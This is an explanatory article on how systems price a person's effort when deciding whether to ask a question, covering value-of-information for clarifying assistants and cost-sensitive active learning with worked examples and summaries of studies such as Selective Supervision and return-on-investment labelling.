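# Charging for human effort when deciding whether to ask

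## What it means to put a price on a question

Many computer systems depend on information that only a person can supply. A program that sorts documents learns from documents that someone has labelled, and an assistant that books travel has to find out what the traveller wants. Such a system can ask a person a question, or query, to get a label, a preference or a clarification. The answer improves what the system does next, but giving it takes effort, which may mean time, mental work or interrupting something else. A system that chooses its own questions needs a way to weigh the improvement against the effort, and most methods do this by giving a question a price, a number that stands for the effort of answering it.

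Most of the methods come from two bodies of research. One is active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples a person labels. The other is research on when an assistant that is uncertain what a person wants should ask a question and when it should get on with the task.

### Asking or acting

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the request "book a flight to London" to show how much people leave out, such as their budget, preferred departure time and tolerance for layovers. They argue that a more capable model would not fill the gap, because the request does not contain the answer. Suppose for simplicity that the traveller wants either the cheapest ticket or a direct flight. Based on past bookings, the assistant estimates a 70% chance that they want the cheapest ticket and a 30% chance that they want a direct flight. Booking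 the right ticket is worth 1 and booking the wrong one is worth 0.

An assistant that acts without asking should book the cheapest ticket, which gives an expected result of 0.7. If it asks and the traveller answers clearly and truthfully, it books the right ticket whatever the traveller wants, and the result is 1. The value of information is the expected gain from acting after an answer rather than before it, which here is 0.3. Subtracting the price of the question gives the net value. With a price of 0.1, the net value is 0.2, and the assistant should ask. With a price of 0.4, the net value is −0.1, and the assistant should book the cheapest ticket and accept a 30% chance of being wrong.

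Dong and colleagues write the same calculation for any number of wishes and acts. Let b(θ) be the probability that the assistant gives to wish θ, and U(θ, a) the worth of act a to a person who has that wish. The value of acting now is

V(b) = max over acts a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), summed over the wishes θ.

A question q has several possible answers y, and each would change the belief from b to some new belief b′. The value of acting after the answer is

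W(q) = Σ p(y) V(b′), summed over the answers y,

where p(y) is the probability of hearing y. The value of information is W(q) − V(b), and the net value is W(q) − V(b) − c, where c is the price. The assistant picks the question with the highest net value and asks it if that value is above zero; otherwise it acts. This is a one-step rule, since it values each question as if the assistant would act right after the answer, although in practice the assistant can run the calculation again and ask something else.

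An answer has value only if it can change the act. If the traveller's reply identifies the true wish 90% of the time, the assistant does best to follow it, and the question is worth 0.2. If the reply is right only 65% of the time, hearing "direct" raises the probability of that wish from 30% to about 44%. The assistant still books the cheapest ticket, so the question is worth nothing, even though the reply made the assistant's belief more accurate. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object on these grounds to choosing questions by expected information gain, a common measure of how far an answer should reduce uncertainty. The measure ignores the reward from the act that follows, so it can give a high score to a question whose answer has no bearing on the task.

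Higher stakes also raise the value of asking. If the right ticket is worth ten times as much, the value of the answer rises from 0.3 to 3, although the probabilities are still 70 and 30 percent. Dong and colleagues included this contrast in an experiment on a guessing game, in which a correct guess of an animal earned 1 and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. An assistant that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold would treat the two tasks alike unless someone reset the threshold for each.

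Papers use the phrase "value of information" in two ways. Decision analysts mean the gain from having the answer, which is 0.3 in the travel example. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues mean the whole expected value of acting after the answer, which is 1. Their assistant compares 1 minus the price with the 0.7 it would get by acting now, which leads to the same decision as comparing the gain with the price. Decision analysts also measure the gain in more than one way. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the increase in expected utility from the buying price, the most that a decision-maker should pay for the information. In the setting it studies, its results count against using the increase in expected utility when attitude to risk is important. Both measures are 0.3 under the simple 0-and-1 scoring of the travel example.

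The system may also need to ask about a fact rather than a wish. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that gives a language-model agent a brief and some records, and gives a simulated operator the day's notes. A mathematical solver computes regret, which is how much worse the plan can turn out if the agent never learns a given note. Some hidden facts, included as controls, don't change the best plan, so an agent that asks about everything gains nothing from some of its questions. This way of valuing a question needs no human judges, but it measures only the benefit of asking and leaves out the operator's effort in answering.

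The travel example assumes that the booking is final, a simplification that matters later. If the traveller can easily correct a wrong booking, the assistant loses less by acting first, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their assistant often had no reason to ask when such corrections were available.

### Why active learning counts every question as equal

In the usual form of active learning, the learner starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples and a model trained on a few labelled ones. It scores the pool, sends the most useful example to a person, adds the label to its training data, retrains, and repeats. Zhang, Strubell and Hovy (2022), in *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*, call uncertainty sampling, in which the learner picks the example whose label the model is least sure of, probably the simplest and most widely used way of scoring. The gain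 from a label is spread over every later prediction, so it is harder to calculate than the gain from an answer about one flight booking, and scores such as uncertainty are used as stand-ins for it.

Active learning has mostly left out prices. In *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021) list two of its traditional central assumptions as that every annotation costs the same and that the annotator is always available and always right. Zhang and colleagues report that most studies of language tasks still assume equal costs, under the name "unit cost".

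Assuming that every label costs the same is convenient because the learner can then ignore price when it chooses what to ask. Subtracting the same cost from each candidate's usefulness, or dividing by it, doesn't change their order, so price affects only when to stop. Unequal prices can reverse the order. For example, a contract might take 60 seconds to label and improve the model by 0.3 on some scale, while an email might take 5 seconds and improve it by 0.2. At equal cost, the contract comes first. At a price of 0.003 per second, the contract has a net value of 0.12 and the email 0.185, so the email comes first.

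The convention was easy to adopt for several reasons. Active learning aims for high accuracy with fewer labels, and if every label costs the same, a researcher can report savings by counting labels. On crowdsourcing platforms, as Herde and colleagues point out, requesters often pay a constant rate per query. Each label then costs the requester the same, however long the worker spends on it. Probably the most important reason is that most studies, as Zhang and colleagues note, simulate annotation on data that people labelled long before. The program hides the labels and reveals one for each query. Nobody answers questions during the experiment, so there is no answering time to record, and nobody waits while the model retrains.

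The pay argument holds only for the person who pays. A flat fee shifts the variation in effort onto the worker, and the argument doesn't apply when users answer unpaid. The simulation argument explains a habit but doesn't justify it. Zhang and colleagues add that active learning tends to pick difficult and ambiguous examples, which may take more effort to label. If they do, a count of labels would overstate the savings.

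### Two meanings of "cost-sensitive"

The term "cost-sensitive" has two meanings in this literature. Some work uses it for the cost of getting an answer, and some for the unequal cost of different errors. *Nonparametric active learning for cost-sensitive classification* (Ndjia Njike and Siebert, 2023) explains the second meaning with fraud detection. A bank that approves a fraudulent transaction may suffer a huge loss, while a bank that refuses a legitimate one loses the transaction fee. The paper distinguishes this prediction cost from the labelling cost, which is the effort of determining a label.

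In *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification*, Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues (2017) also study errors, and they say in a footnote that "cost" does not mean labelling effort. Their algorithm, COAL, learns to predict the cost of each possible label for an example and chooses the label with the lowest predicted cost. It asks a person for the cost of predicting a particular label only if that label could still turn out to be the best. The costs are therefore the answers people give, and the researchers measure the effort of answering separately, by the number of examples a person has to inspect and the total number of costs the person has to judge. They keep both counts because it is unclear whether three judgements on one example are more work than one judgement on each of three examples. On a collection of Reuters news texts, COAL did better than ordinary training while making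 16 times fewer queries. The time this saves depends on how long each judgement takes.

In the travel example, making one error worse than the other changes the value of an answer but not the charge for the traveller's effort in giving it. Suppose that booking the cheapest ticket for a traveller who needed a direct flight now scores −4, because a missed connection ruins the trip, while the opposite mistake still scores 0. Booking the cheapest ticket then has an expected result of 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, and booking the direct flight has an expected result of 0.3. An assistant that has to act at once should therefore book the direct flight, even though the traveller is less likely to want it. A perfect answer still leads to 1, so its value rises from 0.3 to 0.7, but giving it takes the traveller no more effort than before.

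Herde and colleagues combine misclassification cost and annotation cost in one objective. The learner seeks the sequence of questions that minimises their sum, often under a cap on total annotation cost. The researchers add that the two costs must be on the same scale, or someone must convert them. A bank can state both in money. The traveller's assistant needs to know how much ten seconds of the traveller's attention is worth relative to a well-chosen flight, and it can't get that figure from its beliefs about the traveller's wishes or from the payoff of the booking.

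### Three questions about any price

The price of a question may come from a wage, a measured or predicted time, a user setting, or an assumption. Herde and colleagues cite a voice mail labelling task that used message length as a proxy for effort, at one US cent per second. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set the costs of reading a question, writing an answer and receiving a wrong action. Dong and colleagues choose a fixed cost c per question and repeat their experiments at several values of c. Their method matches or beats the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which is good evidence that it adapts to the price it is given, but the experiments don't show which of those prices, if any, a real user would find realistic.

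The survey by Herde and colleagues lists four cost schemes for active learning. The cost may be the same for every question, or it may vary with the annotator, the question, or both, as when annotators earn different hourly wages and long documents take longer. An assistant that uses one c for all its users adopts the simplest of these schemes, so it asks an annoyed user as many questions as a patient one.

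An error in the price matters only when it changes whether the assistant asks. In the travel example, the answer is worth 0.3, so the assistant asks whenever the price is below 0.3. If the true effort of answering is 0.2, a mistaken price of 0.25 does no harm, because the assistant still asks. A mistaken price of 0.4 stops it from asking, and the traveller loses 0.1, the value of the answer minus the effort of giving it. The loss depends on how far the true effort is from the value of the answer.

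Researchers have charged for human effort in four ways. The first is to divide a label's expected usefulness by the time it takes, and to request the labels with the highest benefit per second first. The second is to measure labelling effort and prediction errors in the same unit, and to request a label only while the errors it should prevent outweigh the effort of labelling. The third is to use an assistance game, a model in which a person and an assistant share one reward function that only the person knows, and the effort of questions, answers and corrections is a loss to both. The fourth is to limit a person's total questions or time. This limit implies a price per second, called the shadow price, because time spent on one question is unavailable for another.

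## Dividing the benefit of a label by the time it takes

Suppose a company pays an annotator for one hour and wants the most accurate model it can get from that hour. The contract from the earlier example takes 60 seconds to label and improves the model by 0.3, and the email takes 5 seconds and improves it by 0.2. If improvements add up, an hour of contracts gives 60 × 0.3 = 18, and an hour of emails gives 720 × 0.2 = 144. If the pool holds only 300 emails, the annotator should label all of them in the first 25 minutes, for a gain of 60, and then label 35 contracts in the other 35 minutes, for a gain of 10.5.

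The general rule is to divide the benefit of each label by the seconds it takes and start with the highest result. Labeling an email yields a benefit of 0.04 per second, and labeling a contract yields 0.005. If any of the hour goes to contracts while emails remain, moving that time to emails raises the total benefit.

The company can rank labels by this ratio without knowing what a second is worth. If it measured improvement on a scale ten times larger, or time in minutes, every ratio would change by the same factor and the order would stay the same. The assistant that books flights did need an exchange rate between time and benefit, because it had to weigh ten seconds of the traveller's attention against a better ticket. Subtracting the value of the time a label takes from its benefit also requires an exchange rate, and can put the same labels in a different order. The ratio helps the company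 choose which labels to collect in the hour, but it can't show whether another hour is worth buying.

### Informative examples tend to be slow

Active learning saves less effort than the number of labels suggests if the examples it selects take longer to label. Hachey, Alex and Becker looked for this effect in real annotation in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task* (2005). Two doctoral students in astrophysics marked instrument names, the names and types of celestial objects, and spectral features in abstracts of radio astronomy papers. Both students labelled the same 1,000 randomly chosen sentences, and the researchers had timings for the work.

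The researchers then sorted the sentences by how strongly two versions of a model disagreed about them, a common way of scoring usefulness. This score also affects the length of the sentences selected, so they divided each annotation time by the number of tokens (roughly, words). The sentences with the most disagreement between the models generally took longer per token, and the two students agreed less often on how to label them.

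Average disagreement correlated only weakly with time per token (0.157, or 0.216 without the sentences in which neither student found a name). A score that used only the most disputed token in each sentence did not correlate with time. The researchers acknowledge that sentence length and the number of names per sentence complicate the comparison.

Active learning still reduced the amount of labeling needed. In a live run with the same students, the model reached an F-score of 76 (a measure that combines the share of the names it finds that are correct with the share of the true names that it finds) after about 24,000 tokens. With random sentences it needed about 39,000, so active learning saved 38.5% of the tokens. If each selected token had taken 20% longer to label, the saving in time would have been about 26%. The selected tokens would have had to take over 60% longer each to eliminate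 the saving.

The students also agreed less on the slow examples. A label that two trained people dispute is more likely to be wrong, so a slow example may help the model less than its score suggests, and dividing by time doesn't correct for that.

### Return on investment

Three research groups independently proposed dividing by cost in 2008. One of them, at Brigham Young University, called the rule return on investment and reported good results in tagging English words with their parts of speech. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2015), in *An Analytic and Empirical Evaluation of Return-on-Investment-Based Active Learning*, from the same university, give the formula and work out when it is the best possible rule. The learner should request the example x with the highest value of

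(benefit(x) − cost(x)) / cost(x).

Ranking by (benefit(x) − cost(x))/cost(x) doesn't require a common unit for benefit and cost. The expression equals benefit(x)/cost(x) − 1, and subtracting 1 from every ratio doesn't change their order, so the learner can rank by benefit(x)/cost(x) in whatever units it has.

Their analysis also covers a company that doesn't know when its money will run out. They plot the model's total benefit against the total time spent and measure the area under the curve. A larger area means a better model on average over all the points at which the work might stop. Labelling one email and one contract takes 65 seconds and gives a total benefit of 0.5 in either order, but the area is 21.5 with the email first and 11 with the contract first, so starting with the email is better when the work might end early.

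Ranking by the ratio gives the largest area if four conditions hold. A label's benefit and the time it takes must be uncorrelated, and neither may depend on the order of labelling. The model must treat the unknown labels as independent, and the estimates of benefit and time must be exact up to a constant factor. Haertel and colleagues don't claim that real projects meet these conditions. In a pool with many near-identical sentences, for example, labelling one removes most of the benefit of labelling the others. Retraining after each label, as learners usually do, limits this problem.

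To see how much the violations matter, the researchers simulated annotators who correct part-of-speech tags in *Wall Street Journal* text that a program has already tagged. They took the time for each sentence from an earlier study of real annotators:

time = 50.5 + 2.64 × (number of words) + 4.44 × (number of tags corrected).

The formula therefore gives a time of about 112 for a 20-word sentence with two wrong tags, and about 165 for a 40-word sentence with the same number. Doubling the length raises the time by less than half because the formula adds the same fixed amount to every sentence. The researchers then added random variation to match the spread in the original study. Its standard deviation is about 71, which is larger than the difference between those two sentences. Twenty simulated annotators worked for 50 hours each, and the learner had to estimate the formula from the times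 recorded so far.

When the learner knew the exact times, dividing benefit by time beat random choice with every measure of benefit tested, even a dummy measure that gave every sentence the same benefit, which meant labelling the quickest sentences first. With estimated times, every measure did worse, and the dummy did much worse than random choice because the shortest sentences contained disproportionately little information. The test was also generous, because the learner estimated times with a formula of the same form as the one that generated them.

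### A limit, a ranking and a ratio

Tomanek and Hahn (2010), in *A Comparison of Models for Cost-Sensitive Active Learning*, used recorded times instead of simulated ones. Their data was 3,113 newspaper sentences in which annotators had marked the names of people, places and organisations, with a time stamp for each decision. Three-quarters of the sentences took 7.5 seconds or less, and nine in ten took under 15. Tomanek and Hahn trained a model to find the names and compared three ways of accounting for time when choosing sentences.

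The simplest way to account for labeling time is to limit it. The learner discards every sentence that would take longer than a set number of seconds to label, then chooses the most useful of the rest. This means it discards even an exceptionally useful sentence that runs slightly over the limit.

Another method combines ranks. The learner ranks the sentences by usefulness and again by speed, with higher ranks for more useful and for quicker sentences, and computes

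α × (usefulness rank) + (1 − α) × (speed rank),

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Ranks have no units, so the learner never has to compare usefulness with seconds.

The third method is the benefit-cost ratio, which divides the usefulness score by the number of seconds the label takes. The three methods can disagree even on a very small pool, as the table illustrates with invented figures for three sentences and α set at 0.75.

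| Sentence | Usefulness score | Seconds | Combined ranks | Score per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 20 | 2.50 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.85 | 5 | 2.00 | 0.170 |
| C | 0.60 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.150 |

The rank method picks A, although B is almost as useful and takes a quarter of the time, because ranks keep the order of the sentences but not the size of the gaps between them. The ratio picks B, as does a limit of 10 seconds, which removes A. If α drops to 0.5, the ranks of all three sentences come to 2, and the method produces a tie.

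In the experiments the time limit was hard to set. With a limit of 7.5 seconds the model's F-score (here on a scale from 0 to 1) never exceeded 0.84, because the learner ran out of useful sentences that were quick to label. With a limit of 10 seconds it peaked at 0.86. With a limit of 15 seconds it reached 0.88, but the limit excluded so few sentences that the learning curve was the same as with no limit. The results were just as sensitive to the weight α. At 0.5 the rank method did no better than random choice, and at 0.75 it gained early but fell behind later.

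The best method depended on the usefulness score. When the score used the model's confidence in its labelling of the whole sentence, combined ranks did best, and the limit and the ratio performed about equally. When it used the gap between the two most likely labels for each word, no method was clearly best. All three beat ordinary active learning, but only during the first 2,500 to 4,000 seconds of annotation. Tomanek and Hahn attribute this to the size of the pool, because few sentences are both quick to label and useful, and the learner uses them up early. They expect larger gains from larger pools, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

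Reaching an F-score of 0.85 took over 6,060 seconds of annotation with random choice and 3,410 with the ratio, a saving of about 44%. They then added a step in which a person labels only the words that the model is unsure of, and the program fills in the rest. This cut the time to 2,806 seconds, a saving of about 54% over random choice. In earlier work they had reported savings of over 80% for the same step, when they counted tokens and left time out of the selection. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests how much a token count can overstate a method's savings.

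These percentages overstate the gain from dividing by time. Ordinary active learning also beats random choice, so only part of the 44% comes from the ratio. The learner also used the actual time each sentence took, whereas a real project has to predict that time before asking for a label.

### When a higher score doesn't mean proportionally more benefit

The main objection to the ratio is that its numerator is usually a stand-in score, such as uncertainty, and most of these scores weren't designed to be proportional to benefit. Active learning that ignores labeling time uses only the order of the scores, but dividing by time also requires that a score twice as high stand for twice the benefit.

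The least confidence score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to its best labelling of a sentence. A long sentence has an enormous number of possible labellings, so even the best one may have a tiny probability. If that probability is 0.01 for one sentence and 0.0001 for another, the scores are 0.99 and 0.9999. The order is right, but the scores differ by only 1%, so after dividing by time, the first sentence will rank higher if it is slightly more than 1% quicker to label. The learner therefore mostly chooses the quickest sentences, much as it did with the dummy measure. The negative logarithm of the same probabilities gives about 4.6 and 9.2, so the less certain sentence scores twice as high.

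Haertel and colleagues tested both of these scores. Least confidence did no better than random choice with estimated times, while the negative logarithm was among the best. The two scores rank sentences identically before the division, so this is the clearest evidence that the scale alone can ruin the method. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible labels, can fail in the same way. One version considers only the few most likely labellings of a sentence and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. This gives most sentences nearly the same score, and it also did no better than random choice. Versions that don't cut the distribution down this way worked well.

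This accounts for some of the mixed results from 2008. Settles, Craven and Friedland found that the ratio did not beat ordinary active learning on tasks that involve labelling sequences of words, where they used the cut-down entropy. The ratio did help on an ordinary classification task, where they could calculate entropy exactly.

Tomanek and Hahn tried to fix the least-confidence score by rescaling it. They had no measurements of each sentence's true benefit, so they compared least confidence with their word-by-word score multiplied by sentence length, which they considered a good approximation of benefit. The relation was strongly curved, and replacing the least-confidence score u with e^(20u) raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.90. Dividing the raw score by time did worse than random choice, but dividing the rescaled score by time did better than ordinary active learning.

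After rescaling, the invented sentence A counts as about 400 times as useful as C, and B as about 150 times as useful as C. B still ranks first in usefulness per second, but A moves from last to second and C drops to last, even though rescaling leaves the ranking by usefulness unchanged.

One weakness of the repair is that Tomanek and Hahn fitted one score to another, and neither score measured how much the model improved. They also found the number 20 by experiment, and another corpus may need a different number. They prefer the ratio to the limit and the ranks because it has no parameter to tune for each corpus "once a proper calibration function is found", but finding that function is a kind of tuning too. They suggest using ranks when nobody knows a good rescaling.

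Haertel and colleagues measured the benefit directly. They added one labelled sentence to the training data, retrained the model, recorded the change in its accuracy on separate text, and repeated this for at least 1,000 sentences at each stage of learning. No score was as nearly proportional to the measured benefit as the estimated times were to the true times. Even the best scores could be much better at picking the sentences with the highest true benefit per second. The researchers suggest that future projects could use a small labelled set to check how closely a score tracks benefit before annotation begins. This check is practical for a small tagger, but retraining a large model a thousand times would take a great deal of computation.

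The objection therefore applies only to particular scores. It doesn't affect the paid-hour argument, in which the company was assumed to know the benefit of each label. Subtracting the time instead of dividing by it wouldn't help, since the score would still have to be proportional to the benefit, and the learner would also need an exchange rate between seconds and score.

### Long items and whole batches

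The paid-hour argument also depends on the annotator being able to fill the hour exactly. Suppose that ten minutes remain and the pool holds one email, which takes 5 seconds to label and improves the model by 0.2, and one long report, which takes 600 seconds and improves it by 18. The email yields 0.04 per second and the report 0.03, so the annotator labels the email first. That leaves 595 seconds, which is too short for the report, so the company gains 0.2 instead of 18.

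Ignoring time can fail just as badly. If the pool holds 120 emails and a report worth only 0.3, a learner that goes by benefit alone picks the report and uses up the ten minutes, in which the emails would have given 24. Cuong and Xu (2016), in *Adaptive Maximization of Pointwise Submodular Functions With Budget Constraint*, prove that choosing by benefit alone or by benefit per unit of time can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible result. They judge each rule by its result under the least favourable labels, and they allow for diminishing returns, where a label adds less as the learner collects more of them.

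Cuong and Xu also prove that the better of the two rules always achieves more than ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32%, of the best possible result. A learner can't run both rules on the full budget and keep the better result, because every label it requests uses up some of the budget. They therefore suggest giving half of the budget to each rule and keeping all the labels. The 32% guarantee is then much weaker, because it is relative to the best plan for half the budget.

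In many projects the ratio rule loses little. If the benefits of labels add up, it falls short of the best plan by at most the benefit of the first item that doesn't fit in the budget. Most sentences in Tomanek and Hahn's corpus took under 15 seconds, so an annotator can label hundreds in an hour, and the rule loses at most about the benefit of one sentence. The loss can be larger with long documents or videos, or when the learner has to spend a small budget in each round.

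Small budgets per round are common because several annotators often work at once. The learner then has to choose a whole batch before it sees any answers, so it can't re-rank the pool after each label. If it takes the top-ranked examples, it may send out ten near-copies of the same one. In *Far-sighted Active Learning on a Budget for Image and Video Recognition* (2010), Vijayanarasimhan, Jain and Grauman instead choose the set of examples that together would most improve the classifier's training objective within the time budget. Since the learner doesn't know the labels yet, it assumes the labels that would help most. Trying every possible set would take too long, so the method first allows examples to be partly in the set, which gives a smoother problem that it can solve in alternating steps.

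The researchers tested the method on film clips of eight kinds of action and on photographs of 25 kinds of object, with a budget of 300 seconds per round. On average over the categories, it did better than random choice and an active learner that didn't plan for the whole batch, and its results held up better as the budget grew. For the film clips, the researchers used the length of the clip as the labeling time, which assumes that an annotator watches all of it and takes no extra time to decide.

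Morato, Andriotis and Khademi (2025), in *ConBatch-BAL*, propose two simpler rules for the same situation, neither of which divides benefit by time. One takes the most useful example that the remaining budget can cover. The other spreads the budget over the batch by limiting the time for each example to the remaining budget divided by the number of places left. With 300 seconds and ten places, the limit starts at 30 seconds, and if the first example takes 12 seconds, it rises to 32. This works like Tomanek and Hahn's time limit, except that nobody has to guess the right number of seconds in advance.

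Morato and colleagues tested the rules on aerial photographs of buildings in Rotterdam. Some of the tests measured effort as the distance an inspector would have to travel, which depended on the buildings already in the batch. A benefit-per-second list with one fixed ratio per item can't account for this, but Cuong and Xu's version of the ratio can, because it divides by the extra effort that an item adds to those already chosen. When effort was measured as travel distance, both of Morato and colleagues' rules reached the target accuracy in fewer rounds of retraining than random choice did. However, random choice is a weak baseline, and these tests don't show whether dividing by the extra distance would have worked better.

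## Subtracting the labelling cost from the value of a label

A company that ranks labels by benefit per second still has to decide when to stop buying them. If it puts the cost of errors and the annotator's wage in the same currency, it can stop when no remaining label would save more money by preventing errors than it would cost.

The case for measuring value and cost in the same currency is strongest when one budget pays for everything. In *Minimum Cost Active Labeling*, Qiu, Chintalapudi and Govindan (2020) wanted to label every image in a large data set to a target accuracy for the fewest dollars. A classifier can label some of the images, but people have to label the ones that train it, and the training also costs money. Because both costs are in dollars, their method can predict which training set size minimizes the total. In some cases, the total was a sixth of the cost of having people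 label every image.

### When division and subtraction disagree

Suppose question A is worth 10 and takes 30 seconds to answer, and question B is worth 2 and takes 4 seconds. A yields 0.33 per second and B yields 0.5, so dividing by time puts B first. Subtracting the cost of time, at a price of p per second, gives A a net value of 10 − 30p and B a net value of 2 − 4p. These are equal when p is 8/26, or about 0.31. Subtraction puts A first below that price and B first above it.

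| Price per second | Net value of A | Net value of B | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.00 | 1.60 | A first |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.80 | A first |
| 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.72 | B first |
| 0.40 | −2.00 | 0.40 | B only |
| 0.60 | −8.00 | −0.40 | neither |

Which order is better depends on what the person would otherwise do with the time. If they will answer one question and then go back to their own work, A brings 8 more than B for 26 extra seconds, which is worthwhile when their wage is low. If they have a fixed hour and the pool holds plenty of questions like B, they could answer seven and a half of those in the 30 seconds A takes, for a total value of 15. A second of that hour is therefore worth 0.5, whatever the wage, and subtraction at a price of 0.5 per second also rejects A.

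A project can also use division to choose the order and subtraction to choose when to stop. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, apply this combination to finding the best settings for a system that is expensive to test. Their example is a classifier that a company tunes on rented computers. The cloud provider bills for each test, and a worse classifier loses business, so both costs are in money. The researchers add the loss from not finding the best settings to the total spent on tests, and stop when no remaining test has an expected improvement greater than its cost. Ranking tests by expected improvement per dollar fits this rule, because improvement divided by cost falls below 1 exactly when improvement minus cost falls below 0.

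Xie and colleagues prove that the combination does no worse, on average, than stopping after the first test. In their experiments, many other pairings of a ranking rule with a stopping rule did worse than that, largely because their stopping rules ignored the cost of testing.

### The expected cost of every error

In *Selective Supervision* (2007), Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu worked out the subtraction rule for a two-class classifier. They begin with a risk matrix, a table of what each kind of mistake costs. R₁₂ is the cost of putting a class 1 example in class 2, and R₂₁ is the cost of the opposite mistake. Correct answers cost nothing.

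The total risk is the expected cost of errors over all the examples. If the classifier gives an example a probability p of being in class 1, its share of the risk is

- R₁₂(1 − p), if a person has labelled it class 1;
- R₂₁p, if a person has labelled it class 2;
- (R₁₂ + R₂₁)p(1 − p), if nobody has labelled it.

The last expression uses p both for the classifier's decision and as an estimate of the true probability that the example is in class 1. This is a weakness of the method, because if the classifier is confidently wrong about an example, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the example appears to carry almost no risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the risk is hard to estimate when there are very few labels, which is also when the learner most needs to choose its questions well.

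To value a label for example x, the method retrains the classifier twice, once as if a person had put x in class 1 and once as if they had put it in class 2. This gives two possible total risks, J⁺ and J⁻. If J is the total risk now and C(x) the cost of the label, the net value is

J − [p J⁺ + (1 − p) J⁻] − C(x).

Kapoor and colleagues call this whole expression, with the cost already subtracted, the value of information.

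For example, suppose a classifier must decide whether the caller in each of three unlabelled voice messages is close to the recipient, and each mistake costs $10. It gives the first message a 40% chance of being from a close caller and the other two 50% each, so their risks are $4.80, $5 and $5, a total of $14.80. Labelling the first message "close" would raise its probability to 90% and the others to 80%, for a total risk of $7.40. Labelling it "not close" would lower them to 10% and 30%, for a total risk of $9.40. The expected risk after labelling is 0.4 × 7.40 + 0.6 × 9.40 = $8.60, a reduction of $6.20. If the message takes 30 seconds to play and each second costs one cent, labelling costs $0.30 and the net value is $5.90. Of the $6.20 reduction, $3.80 comes from the labelled message and the rest from lower expected risk on the other two.

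The learner requests the label with the highest net value, retrains, and starts again. When the highest net value falls below zero, no single label would reduce the total cost, and the learner can stop. If the cost of a label depends on the answer, the method averages that cost over the possible answers, as it does for the risk. In one illustration, labels for one class cost 1.25 times as much as labels for the other. The examples with the highest net values were near the boundary between the classes and probably belonged to the class that was cheaper to label.

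### Pricing voice mail by the second

Kapoor and colleagues tested the method on 207 voice messages that one person had received over eight months. The classifier had to decide whether the caller was close to the recipient, whether they were calling from a mobile phone, and whether the message was urgent. It used features such as pitch, pauses, time of call and message length. The researchers set the cost of an error at $10 and the cost of a label at one cent per second of message, or $36 an hour.

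They compared the method with random choice, with picking the message that the classifier was least sure of, and with picking the message whose label should change the model most. Each run began with one labelled message per class and added 20 more. Over 20 runs, the researchers report significant gains over all three alternatives in both accuracy and cost. Their table gives the exact figures for random choice:

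| Task | Accuracy, net value | Accuracy, random | Total cost, net value | Total cost, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close caller | 72.9% | 67.8% | $518.50 | $635.00 |
| Mobile phone | 66.9% | 63.0% | $632.20 | $727.60 |
| Urgent | 53.2% | 53.2% | $899.50 | $913.00 |

The urgency classifier did little better than chance with either method. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the features don't separate urgent from ordinary messages well, in which case no choice of labels would help much.

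These results are good evidence for choosing labels by expected reduction in risk, but they hardly test the effect of subtracting the labelling cost. At one cent per second, almost 17 minutes of listening cost as much as one $10 error. In the close-caller task, the final classifier was wrong about 27.1% of the 185 unlabelled messages, or about 50 of them, which accounts for about $500 of the $518.50 total cost. The experiment also stopped after 20 labels in every run, so it didn't test the stopping rule.

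The researchers didn't time anyone either. They assumed that labelling effort grows in proportion to the length of the message, with no fixed amount for opening it or deciding on an answer. But a listener who recognises the caller's voice in the first two seconds can label a long message as quickly as a short one. The assumption is still convenient because the system knows a message's length before it asks.

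### How often the classifier will be used

The total risk in *Selective Supervision* counts each of the 207 messages once and includes no future messages. If the classifier will handle thousands more, each label prevents more errors for the same effort, and a learner that ignores future messages will stop asking for labels too soon. In that case, Kapoor and colleagues say the calculation should cover the classifier's expected use over its lifetime.

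Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021) put this into a formula:

total cost = (1 − accuracy) × cost per error × number of predictions + number of labels × cost per label.

They work through two cases, a classifier that detects breast cancer in mammograms and one that picks customers for an advertising flyer. The mammogram classifier reads 336,000 images a year. The researchers put the cost of a missed cancer at $21,484, the median difference in US insurance payouts between finding the disease at its earliest stage and finding it at stage I or II. They assume that false alarms cost nothing and make up half of the errors, so the average error costs $10,742. A label takes four minutes of a radiologist's time, which costs $13.60. The advertising classifier makes 2,000 predictions. An error loses a $20 sale, and a label costs $1, the price of surveying a customer.

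One more percentage point of accuracy prevents 3,360 errors in the first case, worth about $36 million, which would pay for up to 2.6 million labels. In the second case it prevents 20 errors, worth $400, which would pay for 400 labels. The mammogram figures leave out the harm to patients and the cost of false alarms, but including them would strengthen the case for more labels.

Kapoor and Horvitz, in *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling*, apply the same reasoning to a system that has to interrupt people in order to learn when not to interrupt them. BusyBody is a program that predicts whether a computer user is busy, so that other software can hold back messages that aren't urgent. It learns from a pop-up that asks the user whether they are busy. The value of a pop-up is

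k × (gain per message from the extra label) − cost of the pop-up,

where k is the number of future messages that the system will handle. Kapoor and Horvitz set the cost at 8 if the user is busy and 1 if not. For a user who is busy with probability 70%, the expected cost is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9. If the label should improve the handling of each message by 0.01, the pop-up is worthwhile if the system will handle at least 590 more messages.

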